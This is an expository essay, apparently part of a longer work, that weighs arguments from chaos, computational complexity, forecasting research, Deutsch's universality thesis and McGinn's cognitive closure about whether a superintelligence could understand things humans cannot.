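Some problems are difficult even when nothing about them is uncertain. A delivery company that wants the shortest route through a list of cities may know all the distances, but the number of possible routes grows extremely fast as cities are added. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases of it in a reasonable time. Most researchers believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. The best general method known for finding the exact shortest route takes roughly twice as long for each city added. The number of cities it can handle therefore grows only logarithmically with computing power, as the range of a forecast does with measurement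 precision in a chaotic system. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more cities in the same time.

The web essay *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that results of this kind have no practical bearing on what AI systems or people can do. A proof of NP-hardness concerns methods that must give the exact answer in every case, even the hardest. Companies have particular lists of cities and can accept a route one per cent too long. In 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points from a computer chip design and proved it was the shortest. Genewein and colleagues likewise hold that worst-case limits matter little where good approximations exist.

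Protein folding is an example of a problem that is hard in the worst case but can often be solved in practice. In 1998 computer scientists proved that finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain is NP-hard, even in a very simplified model of a protein. AlphaFold later made accurate predictions for a great many proteins. Natural proteins are not a sample of the worst cases, because living cells need proteins that fold quickly and reliably.

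*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, disputes the wider inference that computational complexity would keep AI weak. Complexity theory describes how the computation required grows as problems get larger. It ignores constant factors, so it doesn't distinguish between a machine and one a thousand times faster. It also leaves out the possibility of acquiring more hardware. Small advantages in intelligence can also bring disproportionate rewards. For example, a competitor with a 55% chance of winning each round will win a best-of-101 match about 84% of the time and a best-of-1,001 match more than 99.9% of the time.

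Complexity theory is still a useful guide to where a superior mind would struggle. In a LessWrong discussion of *Complexity No Bar to AI*, one commenter points out that the way the computation needed to sort a list grows with its length is good evidence that sorting is easy, and that the corresponding result for simulating quantum mechanics is good evidence that it is hard. The commenter thinks the theory is most useful when it measures the average difficulty of getting an approximate answer. Some problems remain hard by that standard, and modern encryption relies on them.

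Some questions can't be answered by any general method, however long it runs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. Henry Rice later extended the result to every question about what programs compute, except trivial ones that have the same answer for all programs. So nobody can write a checker that reliably tells safe AI systems from unsafe ones across all possible programs. A superintelligence that wanted to check its own successor would face the same limit. Humans and a superintelligence could both get around it in particular cases by building systems designed to be easy to prove things about.

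*Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, a set of research notes, describes the physicist Stephen Wolfram's view that for many systems the only way to learn a future state is to simulate every step before it. One of his examples is a row of black and white cells in which a simple rule determines each new row from the last. Nobody knows a much faster way to find the colour of the middle cell in a distant row than to work through all the rows before it, but nobody has proved that no such way exists. For most natural systems, the idea is a conjecture. If Wolfram is right about the cells, a superintelligence could find the colour sooner than we could without understanding any better why the cell has that colour.

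### From limits to a low ceiling

The AI developer Monica Anderson, in 2010, and Neil Lawrence, in 2016, both argued that limits on prediction imply limits on intelligence. Sotala summarises their reasoning in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017). As a mind looks further ahead, the number of possibilities it has to consider grows exponentially, and errors in its model accumulate. Past a certain point, extra intelligence therefore brings little benefit, because seeing slightly further takes vastly more resources. The same would apply to predicting human societies.

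The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), apply the argument to long-term strategy, such as running a company or a country for a decade. They accept that AI will surpass people in engineering, hacking and parts of science, where someone can judge each piece of work on its own merits soon after it is finished, but they doubt that it will gain a similar lead in strategy. A sophisticated weather model is much more accurate than a crude one over days, but over months both do about as well as the historical average. Barak and Edelman expect sophistication to lose its advantage in long-term strategy too, since it involves long periods and many people who are themselves hard to predict.

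To illustrate the difference, they imagine two ways a company might use AI. An AI adviser recommends selling a product at a loss and explains that this will increase the company's market share. An AI chief executive instead follows a strategy that has no short justification. It resembles a chess program's queen sacrifice, which is correct only because there is a good answer to each possible reply, then to each reply to that answer, and so on through a huge tree of moves. The board would have to trust the system blindly and keep to the strategy for years to get any benefit.

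Many people imagine a plan of the second sort when they picture a superintelligence that nobody can follow. Barak and Edelman argue that such plans are of little use outside games. In chess, the rules allow only certain moves and a piece stays where the player put it, but in business or politics, a plan that depends on a hundred particular replies will fail at the first surprise. Plans that survive surprises tend to involve steps such as raising money, making allies and keeping several options open, all of which people can recognise.

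Their evidence from human careers is weaker. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which future heads of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, while future doctors scored about 1.2 above. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, large companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. But companies also want experience, contacts and a taste for the job, and few candidates have all of these. The range of human ability may also be narrow compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligence, so the effect of an extra standard deviation on a Swedish executive's career may reveal little about the effect of a much larger difference.

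In comments on the essay, one reader objected that an AI system would need to find only one long-range strategy that worked, whereas the essay's title implies that none would. Another denied that scientists pursue short-term goals, and gave the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. Richard Hamilton had a plan for proving it long before anyone could tell whether the plan would succeed, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof. A long horizon does not by itself make a task chaotic. Mathematical research does not depend on predicting a chaotic system like the weather, and a mind that could plan fifty years of research might gain a great deal. Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest where success depends on predicting many other people, and they say that they have phrased their claims more confidently than they hold them.

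### What expert forecasters show

Sotala replies to Anderson and Lawrence that the existence of a limit on prediction does not mean people are close to it. His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which volunteers gave probabilities for political events, such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a certain date. Tetlock called the best volunteers superforecasters.

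The contest used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over the possible outcomes, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.18 (0.3² + 0.3²) if the event happens and 0.98 (0.7² + 0.7²) if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.5. At the end of the first year, the superforecasters had a score of 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 0.07. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

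That last comparison suggests that chaos was not what held the other participants back. In a chaotic system, tripling the forecast horizon means cubing the ratio D/d. If the others' information had been a thousand times as precise as they needed, the superforecasters' would have had to be a billion times as precise. But the superforecasters had the same newspapers as everyone else, and some of them spent only a few hours a day on the task. The others must have been losing most of their accuracy to poor judgement rather than to a limit on how predictable the world is.

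Sotala thinks AI could improve predictions further. He cites research suggesting that people imagining how a situation will develop usually track about three causes and six steps, probably because of limited working memory. A machine could track thousands of variables and pursue many lines of enquiry at once. He also notes that superforecasters' predictions became less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest 5%, which suggests that even small differences between their estimates carried information.

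The contest is weaker evidence about the distance between the best people and the best possible forecaster. Differences among people show that most of us forecast less well than is possible, but the superforecasters may have been close to the limit. Chance limits how low a Brier score anyone can expect, and even a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.42 on an event whose true probability is 70%. The superforecasters scored 0.07, which is what a perfect forecaster would expect if every question had an answer that was about 96% likely. The best possible score is 0, so no mind could have improved on theirs by more than 0.07. Harder questions would leave more room for differences in skill, but also for luck.

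The superforecasters used ordinary methods. One of them had to judge whether tests would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He first looked up whether polonium would still be detectable after several years. Then he listed ways it could have got into the body, including poisoning by Israel, poisoning by Palestinian rivals and later contamination to frame Israel, and asked what each would have required. Anyone can follow this reasoning, although few people would have taken the trouble to do it. In forecasting, at least, performance has improved greatly without the reasoning becoming harder to understand.

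### Two predictions about AI

Narayanan and Kapoor claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people are already near the limit in many tasks. They think computers beat people at chess mainly because of speed, and that few tasks outside games reward speed so heavily. Besides their prediction about forecasting geopolitical events, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

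Each prediction contains a condition that is easy to overlook. The forecasting prediction compares AI with teams of people, which did better than individuals of similar training in Tetlock's contest. The persuasion prediction is about getting people to do things that harm themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that most experiments measure something milder. In one evaluation of AI models, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others could give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do of their own accord. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions need to be more precise, because they had not decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as badly calibrated probabilities in forecasting or impatience in persuasion.

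The shortage of data, which they do not mention, gives them some support. Estimating a coin's bias to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 tosses, however intelligent the observer is. The United States has held only 60 presidential elections, under changing conditions. If elections follow a faint pattern that shows up only over thousands of cases, no mind could have learned it from election results alone. A superintelligence would have to get the information elsewhere, for instance from polls or from what millions of people write.

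*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress in AI, accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to think the limit lies at the human level. The group argues that there isn't even a single human level. An observer trying to identify the limit would have chosen professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020, and the first two guesses would already have been wrong. The group compares assuming that the current record is final to seeing the fastest human run at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light.

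This is a good reply to anyone who claims to know that people have reached the limit. It is weaker evidence that the limit is far away, because the record would also keep improving if people were approaching the limit slowly. The AI Futures Project concedes that the room left for improvement in forecasting "may not be very much", and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well. It finds a nearby limit less plausible in a field such as energy generation.

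### How the predictions have fared

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. The evidence on forecasting differs from the evidence on persuasion.

A fair test of the forecasting prediction would give AI systems and trained teams the same geopolitical questions before anyone knew the answers. Tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus came close to this design. In each quarterly contest from mid-2024 to mid-2025, a small group of professionals outperformed software forecasters on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's continuing benchmark, ForecastBench, compares language models with superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute reported a Brier score of about 0.08 for the superforecasters and about 0.10 for the best model, on a version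 of the scale where always answering 50% gives 0.25. The models had been improving steadily, and a straight-line projection showed them matching the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from the end of 2025 to early 2028.

Those results supported the prediction at the time, but much stronger models have appeared since, so they don't show who is ahead now. ForecastBench is also a partial test, because many of its questions are about things like share prices and economic statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, so a tie would not refute them. If the models' scores levelled off near the superforecasters', that would be the best evidence yet that both had reached the irreducible error. A clear and lasting lead for AI over teams on political questions would show that the prediction was wrong.

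Most experiments on persuasion have not tested what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either another participant or GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When the model had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of comparisons that were not ties. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage.

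The human debaters were ordinary volunteers, whereas the prediction is about trained people. People also usually lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the experiment did not test whether a machine can talk people into acting against their own interest. It therefore does not refute the prediction as worded. It does suggest that ordinary persuaders fall short of the limit on persuasion, at least when little is at stake. Trained persuaders may be closer to that limit, and later models may well be more persuasive than GPT-4. The limit may also be lower for harmful requests, since people are more careful when they have more to lose. Testing this by talking people into serious harm would be unethical.

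The model's arguments were in ordinary language, and other people can read and study them afterwards, so the result also does not show that the model used means of persuasion beyond human comprehension.

### Where there is nothing to grasp

Where nothing can be predicted, there is nothing for a superintelligence to understand that humans miss. If a superintelligence and a child had the same rough view of a fair die being thrown, neither would understand the outcome better than the other, because both could know only the odds. The same applies to a chaotic system past its forecast horizon. A mind with a slightly longer horizon knows a little more, but people can understand what it knows and why its knowledge runs out.

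Limits on prediction therefore weaken the idea that a superintelligence could foresee next year's news by finding patterns in events that look random to us. If many of these events really are random, there is no pattern in them for it to find. This argument applies only to events that no mind could predict, not to cases where people mistake a complicated pattern for chance, as the ordinary forecasters in Tetlock's contest presumably did with some of the events that superforecasters got right.

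Computational hardness is different because a hard problem has a definite answer that one mind may find and another may not. A thousand-digit number, for example, has the same factors whether or not anyone finds them. If a superintelligence found them, a person with an ordinary computer could check the result instantly by multiplying, without knowing how the machine had done it. Many of the hard problems that matter in practice also have solutions that are difficult to find but easy to check. A machine could be far ahead of us on such problems, and the reasons behind its discoveries could be difficult to follow. Chemistry, engineering and much of biology are also far more predictable than elections, and the limits in physics and computer science do not settle whether humans could understand a superintelligence's work in those fields.

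## Universality: the claim that humans can understand anything that can be explained

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks people can understand anything that any mind can explain, no matter how advanced a superintelligence becomes. In his view, human minds are flexible in the way a phone is, which can act as a timer, a map or a chessboard depending on the program it runs. His argument takes an idea about computers that Alan Turing published in 1936 and applies it to explanations.

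### One machine for every program

In 1936 a "computer" was usually a clerk who did sums for a living. Turing asked what such a clerk does when following fixed rules, and designed an imaginary machine that does the same. The machine has a paper tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and it reads one square at a time. A table of rules determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which internal state it enters next, based on the symbol it reads and its current state.

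For example, a machine can add one to a binary number by starting at the right-hand end. If it finds a 1, it changes the 1 to a 0 and moves left. If it finds a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. Given 1011, which is eleven, it produces 1100, which is twelve.

Turing then described a single machine that can do the work of all the others. Any machine's table of rules can be written as a string of symbols on the universal machine's tape. The universal machine follows those rules and does what the other machine would have done. Phones and laptops are universal in this sense, so each can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory.

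A universal machine needs unlimited memory, which no real computer has. But a laptop that runs out of memory only needs more storage, while no amount of storage would let a kitchen timer play chess. Even a universal machine can't compute everything. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) argues that people are "universal explainers". The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

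1. Human brains are computationally universal, so with enough time and memory a person could carry out any computation that another mind can.
2. People can create and criticise explanations without limit, and no subject is closed to them.
3. Tools can make up for any shortage of speed or memory.
4. Therefore no other mind, alien or artificial, differs from ours in kind.

The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply. If Rees meant that our brains are too slow or have too little memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. Deutsch quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If Rees meant that other minds could grasp things we could not grasp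 with any amount of help, Deutsch thinks he was claiming that the world is not explicable. Deutsch compares this to believing in the supernatural, and says that anyone who accepts a realm that only superhumans can explain need never have given up the Greek myth of Persephone, which explained the seasons.

The second half of this reply assumes what Deutsch needs to prove. A thing is explicable if some mind can explain it, even if humans cannot follow the explanation. Rees doubted that humans can understand everything explicable, and the comparison with Persephone does not refute him. It is more useful as a warning against declaring a subject beyond human understanding without saying why. Someone could make the same claim about any unsolved problem, and people who had accepted such claims in the past would have abandoned questions that science later answered.

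In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch divided his argument into hardware and software. On hardware, he said that speed and memory are the brain's only limits, and that people could speed up their own thinking with whatever technology makes another mind faster. On software, he asked whether some concepts could be inherently incomprehensible to people. Some people think that other minds might have special hardware for such concepts, as a brain might have a part devoted to love or mathematical insight. Deutsch replied that any such part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical and chemical signals. An artificial device that computed the same signals could therefore do the same job, and could be added to the brain of someone born without that part.

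The first premise is the easiest to defend. Turing based his machine on a person with pencil and paper, so anyone who can follow a table of rules can do what the machine does. The second premise, about creating explanations, has much less support. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes Deutsch describing science as seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, and criticising and testing them. He believes people acquired this general ability in a single jump. He compares it with number systems, where Roman numerals become unmanageable for large numbers but ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number. He guesses that any true AI would also be a general-purpose explainer, and so would be a person like us.

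A system is universal only with respect to some range of things. The ten digits, for example, can express any whole number, but they can't write out the square root of 2 exactly. For computation, the range is well defined, because in the 1930s several mathematicians proposed very different definitions of computation that proved to be equivalent. Nobody has found a comparable definition for explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, restate Deutsch's idea as a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", according to which humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence in a certain class. They call the principle a conjecture, offer no arguments that it is true, and leave the definition of the class to future work.

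Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, a hostile review of the book, argues that Rees's view is more scientific because people evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes. But people understand a good deal about black holes, so what an ability evolved for does not determine how far it can reach. The review's better example is quantum mechanics, which physicists accept because it predicts experiments extremely accurately, although they disagree about what it implies about reality. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense because he believes a particle takes every path open to it, each in a different universe, but most physicists do not share this interpretation. A century of disagreement shows that people can predict things long before they understand them, but not that they will never understand them.

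### A trillion operations by hand

The first premise allows for unlimited time, and imitating even a present-day AI system by hand would take a great deal of it. A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations for every parameter, or stored number, that the model uses. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, so it needs about 8 × 10^11 operations. DeepSeek-V3, from the same year, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and needs about 7 × 10^10. Leading companies generally keep the sizes of their best models secret, but a trillion (10^12) operations per token is a reasonable round figure for a large model that uses most of its parameters.

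A person who did one operation a second without sleeping would need about 31,700 years to do the trillion operations behind a single token, and nearly 16 million years for a page of 500 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses fewer operations, but one of its tokens would still take about 2,300 years. If the world's eight billion people could divide the work perfectly, they would finish a trillion operations in about two minutes, but none of them would have learned anything about what the token meant or why the model produced it.

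Deutsch can answer that nobody needs to do this by hand, because computers can do it, and that understanding rarely requires retracing every step. For example, people can understand how a pocket calculator finds square roots without following each calculation. The figure of 31,700 years therefore shows only that people could not keep up with a superintelligence by imitating it. Its results might still have explanations short enough for people to understand.

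Some explanations may be too long for a person to read. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for sixty years would get through about 2.6 billion words. If the shortest explanation of some discovery ran to ten billion words, no one could read it in a lifetime, though a machine might be able to use all of it at once. Deutsch could reply that people would divide the reading among themselves, or invent concepts that made the explanation shorter, as algebra did for problems that mathematicians once had to write out in words. This has often worked, but nothing guarantees that every explanation can be shortened enough.

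### Running a program and understanding it

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a large rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules prescribe, and passes them back. To the people outside, the answers read like a native speaker's. Searle concluded that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, and some reply that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese. But the case against Deutsch requires only that the man himself doesn't understand Chinese, and hardly anyone thinks he does.

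Someone who carried out a superintelligence's program by hand would be in the same position as the man in the room. If the program proved a new theorem, the person would have written out the proof but might have no idea what it was about. One commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* uses this to distinguish Einstein's use of a pencil from mere rule-following. When Einstein worked something out on paper, he took the important points back into his head and could reason further with them. The commenter adds that as a small child he could have learned to shuffle the symbols of Boolean logic, the rules by which computer circuits combine true and false, but he would not have known what the rules were for and could not have worked them out again if he had forgotten them.

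Running a program is different from understanding it, which limits how much the first premise can support the argument. If a person simulated a superintelligence's mind, very slowly and with a huge amount of paper, any understanding of its discoveries would belong to the simulated mind, just as a laptop's operating system does not acquire the abilities of the programs it runs. Deutsch has good reason to accept this, because he thinks that ordinary computers are universal but that today's chatbots do not think, which implies that a universal computer is not automatically a universal explainer. The argument therefore depends on his second premise, that the human mind can come to grasp any explanation, and Turing's result does not establish that.

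### Differences between people

If all people are universal explainers, it is odd that many can't follow ordinary explanations. Patel's essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI* (2022) argues that Deutsch's theory fails because it can't explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid. In the interview, he cited a national survey of adult literacy in the United States that placed 21 to 24% of people in the lowest of five levels. He said these people could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing.

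Deutsch accepted that some people have brain damage that limits what they can learn, but he thought that a group as large as 24% must differ from others in software, by which he meant what they have learned and what they want to learn. He gave the example of the podcaster Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. When some of Deutsch's relatives were forced to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Deutsch thought that someone from a culture that did not value logic could come to understand quantum computing, but would have to learn much more than a language to do so.

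The survey supports Deutsch more than Patel's description of it suggests. Its 1993 report found that many people at the lowest level could add up a deposit slip. A quarter of the people at that level were immigrants who may still have been learning English, a third were 65 or older, and nearly two-thirds had left school before finishing it. Lack of schooling and unfamiliarity with English are therefore likely causes of many of the low scores, though the figures don't rule out differences in ability.

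Patel's evidence from twins is harder for Deutsch to explain. Patel said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised by different families have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly the same as that between one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere, and that adoptive parents might treat children differently because of some feature of their appearance, which identical twins would share. This is possible, but he did not say what the feature was, so his explanation falls short of his own standards.

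Deutsch had a better answer available. Even if genes account for much of the difference in people's test scores, they might do so by making some brains faster or giving them more working memory, and his theory already allows for such differences. Twin studies measure how people differ under existing conditions, not what any of them could learn in a thousand years with a patient teacher. But they are still strong evidence about what people can learn in practice. If some adults never manage to follow a subject that others pick up in a term, a superintelligence might well know things that no human could learn in a lifetime.

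### Whether people are a weaker class of machine

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that differences in capacity between people and a superintelligence amount to a difference in kind. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he claims that people are in practice a weaker class of machine than a superintelligence would be. He relies on results about formal languages, which are sets of strings of symbols. A machine recognises a language if it can tell whether any given string belongs to it.

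The finite automaton, the simplest class of machine, has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, so it cannot recognise the language of properly balanced brackets. For example, an automaton with ten states might read anywhere from zero to ten opening brackets. That makes eleven possible runs, so at least two of them, perhaps those of three and seven brackets, must leave it in the same state. If three closing brackets follow, the first string balances and the second does not, but the automaton must accept both or reject both because it processes the same input from the same state.

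A stronger machine, the pushdown automaton, has a stack of notes from which it can take only the top one. It can recognise balanced brackets by adding a note for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. But it can't recognise the language in which a run of a's is followed by runs of b's and c's of the same length. Turing machines can recognise both languages and many others. Yampolskiy suggests that people would be unable to understand a superintelligence's explanations, just as a finite automaton is unable to recognise balanced brackets.

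The analogy holds for an unaided person with limited memory, who will fail on patterns that a machine with more memory can handle. To support it, Yampolskiy cites Manuel Blum and Santosh Vempala's model of the computations people can do in their heads, such as working out a password from the name of a website. But people can also write things down. A Turing machine is a finite automaton with a tape it can write on, so a notebook is enough to move a person from the weakest class to the strongest.

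A superintelligence would not belong to a higher computational class than people with notebooks. Any physical machine has limited memory, so strictly speaking it is a finite automaton with an enormous number of states. Yampolskiy accepts that such systems would not have infinite memory, but says that in practice people are not in the same class as a superintelligence, "even if theoretically, given infinite time, they are". He thus concedes the claim about what is possible in principle, leaving a difference of quantity that may still be huge.

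Recognising a language also differs from understanding it. A pushdown automaton classifies strings of brackets without error and without understanding anything. A schoolchild may fully understand what makes brackets balance, but would lose count in a string of a million.

Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it can never fully understand a mind that has many more. This would be true if understanding a thing required a separate mental state for each of its states. But anyone can understand a row of 10^20 light switches, which has more possible settings than a brain is likely to have states. Yampolskiy also expects a barrier at any concept that would require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored so high. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, and fewer than one person in 10^23 would reach it if scores followed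 a bell curve. Nobody has reached it because of how the scale works, so the lack of such scores isn't evidence of how difficult concepts can be.

His argument about length is more persuasive. A chess program can explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. That explanation is a proof, and proofs can be too long for anyone to follow. He also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but the theorem limits a superintelligence as much as it limits humans if both rely on the same axioms. Deutsch told Patel that even if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, people could still write it into their equations and study its properties.

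### Whether an augmented human still counts

Deutsch answers most objections about speed and memory by arguing that people can augment themselves. If a machine can think a million times faster than a brain, people can use the same technology in their own heads. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog critique, objects that this changes the subject, because radical augmentation would produce a different kind of intelligence and wouldn't show what humans can do.

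Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the augmentation adds. An implant that gave a woman more working memory would presumably leave her with the same beliefs, interests and standards of argument. She could hold more in mind at once, much as she can now with a notebook. Deutsch can fairly count this as something humans could do in principle.

If a person needed an implant to supply a missing kind of insight, then more time and memory would not have been enough, and her mind would differ in kind from one that had this insight from the start. Deutsch's suggestion that an artificial device could replace any special hardware therefore doesn't help people as they are now. Simulating the device with pencil and paper, as he might suggest, would leave her in the position of the man in Searle's room, unless the simulated signals reached her brain in time to affect her thinking, which would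 again require an implant.

In the interview, Deutsch also said that an ape could probably have a fully human intellect if someone rewired its brain neuron by neuron. By that standard, even Rees's chimpanzee can understand quantum theory. "Can understand" then means very little, because it covers anything a creature might do after being turned into a different one. The website Fourmilab's review of Deutsch's book goes further and includes "our own intellectually transcendent descendents" among the tools that might help people explain everything. But people today don't understand something just because their remote descendants will.

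Deutsch's case is strongest when a mind changes gradually, since a child who grows up to be a physicist is still the same person. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* accepts that if hardware slowly became part of his mind, his future self might understand anything. But he adds that this future self could not explain it to his present self, just as he could not explain advanced semiconductor physics to himself as a small child.

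If humans would need implants to understand some things, that matters a great deal for supervising a superintelligence. No implant yet lets anyone think at a computer's speed, and if a superintelligence arrived before one did, its supervisors would have to rely on their unaided brains. The need for implants may not matter to someone who only wonders whether parts of reality will stay beyond human understanding forever.

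### A conjecture about what is possible in principle

Patel asked Deutsch whether he had a strong reason, in principle, to think people who call some problems insoluble are wrong. Deutsch said no. He called his view a philosophical theory that no experiment could refute, and said every claim of insolubility he had seen was a bad explanation. He thinks anyone who calls something impossible should explain why, as mathematicians do when they prove that no method can decide a certain question.

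This is a reasonable demand, and Rees's remark about the chimpanzee does not meet it. But Deutsch has no proof of his own sweeping claim that nothing explicable is beyond us. The lack of known counterexamples is only weak evidence for it, because people could not easily point to a concept that no human can form. The philosophers Colin McGinn and Jerry Fodor have given reasons to think that a mind's constitution can keep it from forming certain concepts.

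In principle, a person with enough time and paper could carry out any computation that a superintelligence could. It is also possible, though unproved, that people with enough time, memory and teaching could grasp anything that a superintelligence could explain. If so, a superintelligence's greater speed and memory would not by themselves put any subject permanently beyond human understanding.

None of this determines how much people could understand in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that no one can effectively translate into human terms, as opposed to merely unfamiliar ones, which people could learn with effort and a good explanation. They also state a weaker form of their principle, that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of such an intelligence. Even the weaker form sets no time limit, so it could be true of a system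 whose reasoning took a thousand years to explain. Someone who had a week to decide whether to follow that system's advice would have to do so without understanding it.

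## Cognitive closure: the claim that some things are beyond any human

Deutsch thinks that anyone who declares a subject beyond human understanding should explain why. The philosopher Colin McGinn tried to do this for consciousness in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He argued that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, and that this explanation is no more miraculous than an account of how the liver produces bile. But he thought that people cannot form the concept of that property, so they could never understand the explanation.

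### Minds with built-in limits

McGinn called this condition cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey can grasp some things that a rat cannot, and the idea of an electron is presumably closed to a monkey, even though electrons are real.

McGinn imagined a mind that works as David Hume thought human minds do, so that all its ideas are copies of things it has perceived. This mind could notice that gas in a sealed flask pushes harder on the walls when heated, and wonder why. But having never perceived a molecule, it could never form the idea of one, so the physical world would always puzzle it.

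According to Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, McGinn's work implies three conditions that ignorance must meet to count as closure. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind itself. Our inability to observe what lies past the edge of the visible universe does not count, because any being in our position would have the same trouble. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle, and not just for lack of time or money. Third, it must put the true theory completely out of reach.

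McGinn built on the work of the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are in principle equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. Fodor argued in 1983 that any finite mind has some built-in structure that limits the thoughts it can have, a condition he called epistemic boundedness. His argument does not depend on evolution, so it applies to artificial minds too. If he is right, even a superintelligence would be unable to think some thoughts.

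### The argument from biology

The usual argument for closure starts from the fact that human brains evolved:

1. Every evolved mind has a particular structure, which limits the concepts it can form.
2. Humans have evolved minds.
3. So there are concepts that humans cannot form.
4. Nothing guarantees that the concepts humans can form are enough to state every truth.
5. So some truths probably lie beyond human understanding.

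Chomsky calls the existence of limits on human understanding a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that if our ancestors could raise children without understanding the universe, natural selection would not have favoured brains that could understand it.

The first premise is less obvious than it looks, because a fixed structure can have an unlimited range. Ten digits, for example, are enough to write any whole number. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which can do only a few things, while humans are more like universal computers. This is close to Deutsch's view and has the same weakness, since an unlimited range need not include everything.

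The last step is weaker still, because if nothing guarantees that we can grasp every truth, it follows only that some truths may be beyond us, not that any probably are. McGinn called this "just a possibility claim" before arguing separately about consciousness.

Pinker's point about economy resembles the objection to Deutsch that people did not evolve to understand black holes, and the same reply can be made to both. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded on such grounds that humans would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since then.

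### McGinn's case about consciousness

McGinn considered two ways people might discover the property that links brain and experience. They could look inward, but introspection reveals only experiences, not how they depend on the brain. They could also study the brain from outside, but they would perceive it as an object in space, with parts that move and interact, and McGinn thought no spatial property could make the link to experience intelligible.

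Scientists often posit things they can't perceive, as they did when they thought of molecules as very small objects. But McGinn argued that they do so only to explain what they observe. Since observations of the brain are physical, he reasoned, a physical explanation will always be enough, and nobody who starts from those observations will ever need the missing concept.

McGinn makes a real argument about how people form concepts, but its premise is weak. He asks readers to imagine any perceptible feature of the brain that would remove the mystery of consciousness, and predicts that they will fail. Their failure would be weak evidence, because people usually can't imagine a good explanation before someone has found it. Physicists have also formed concepts very unlike anything they observe. In quantum mechanics, they describe a particle's state with complex numbers, whose squared magnitudes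 give the probabilities of different measurement results.

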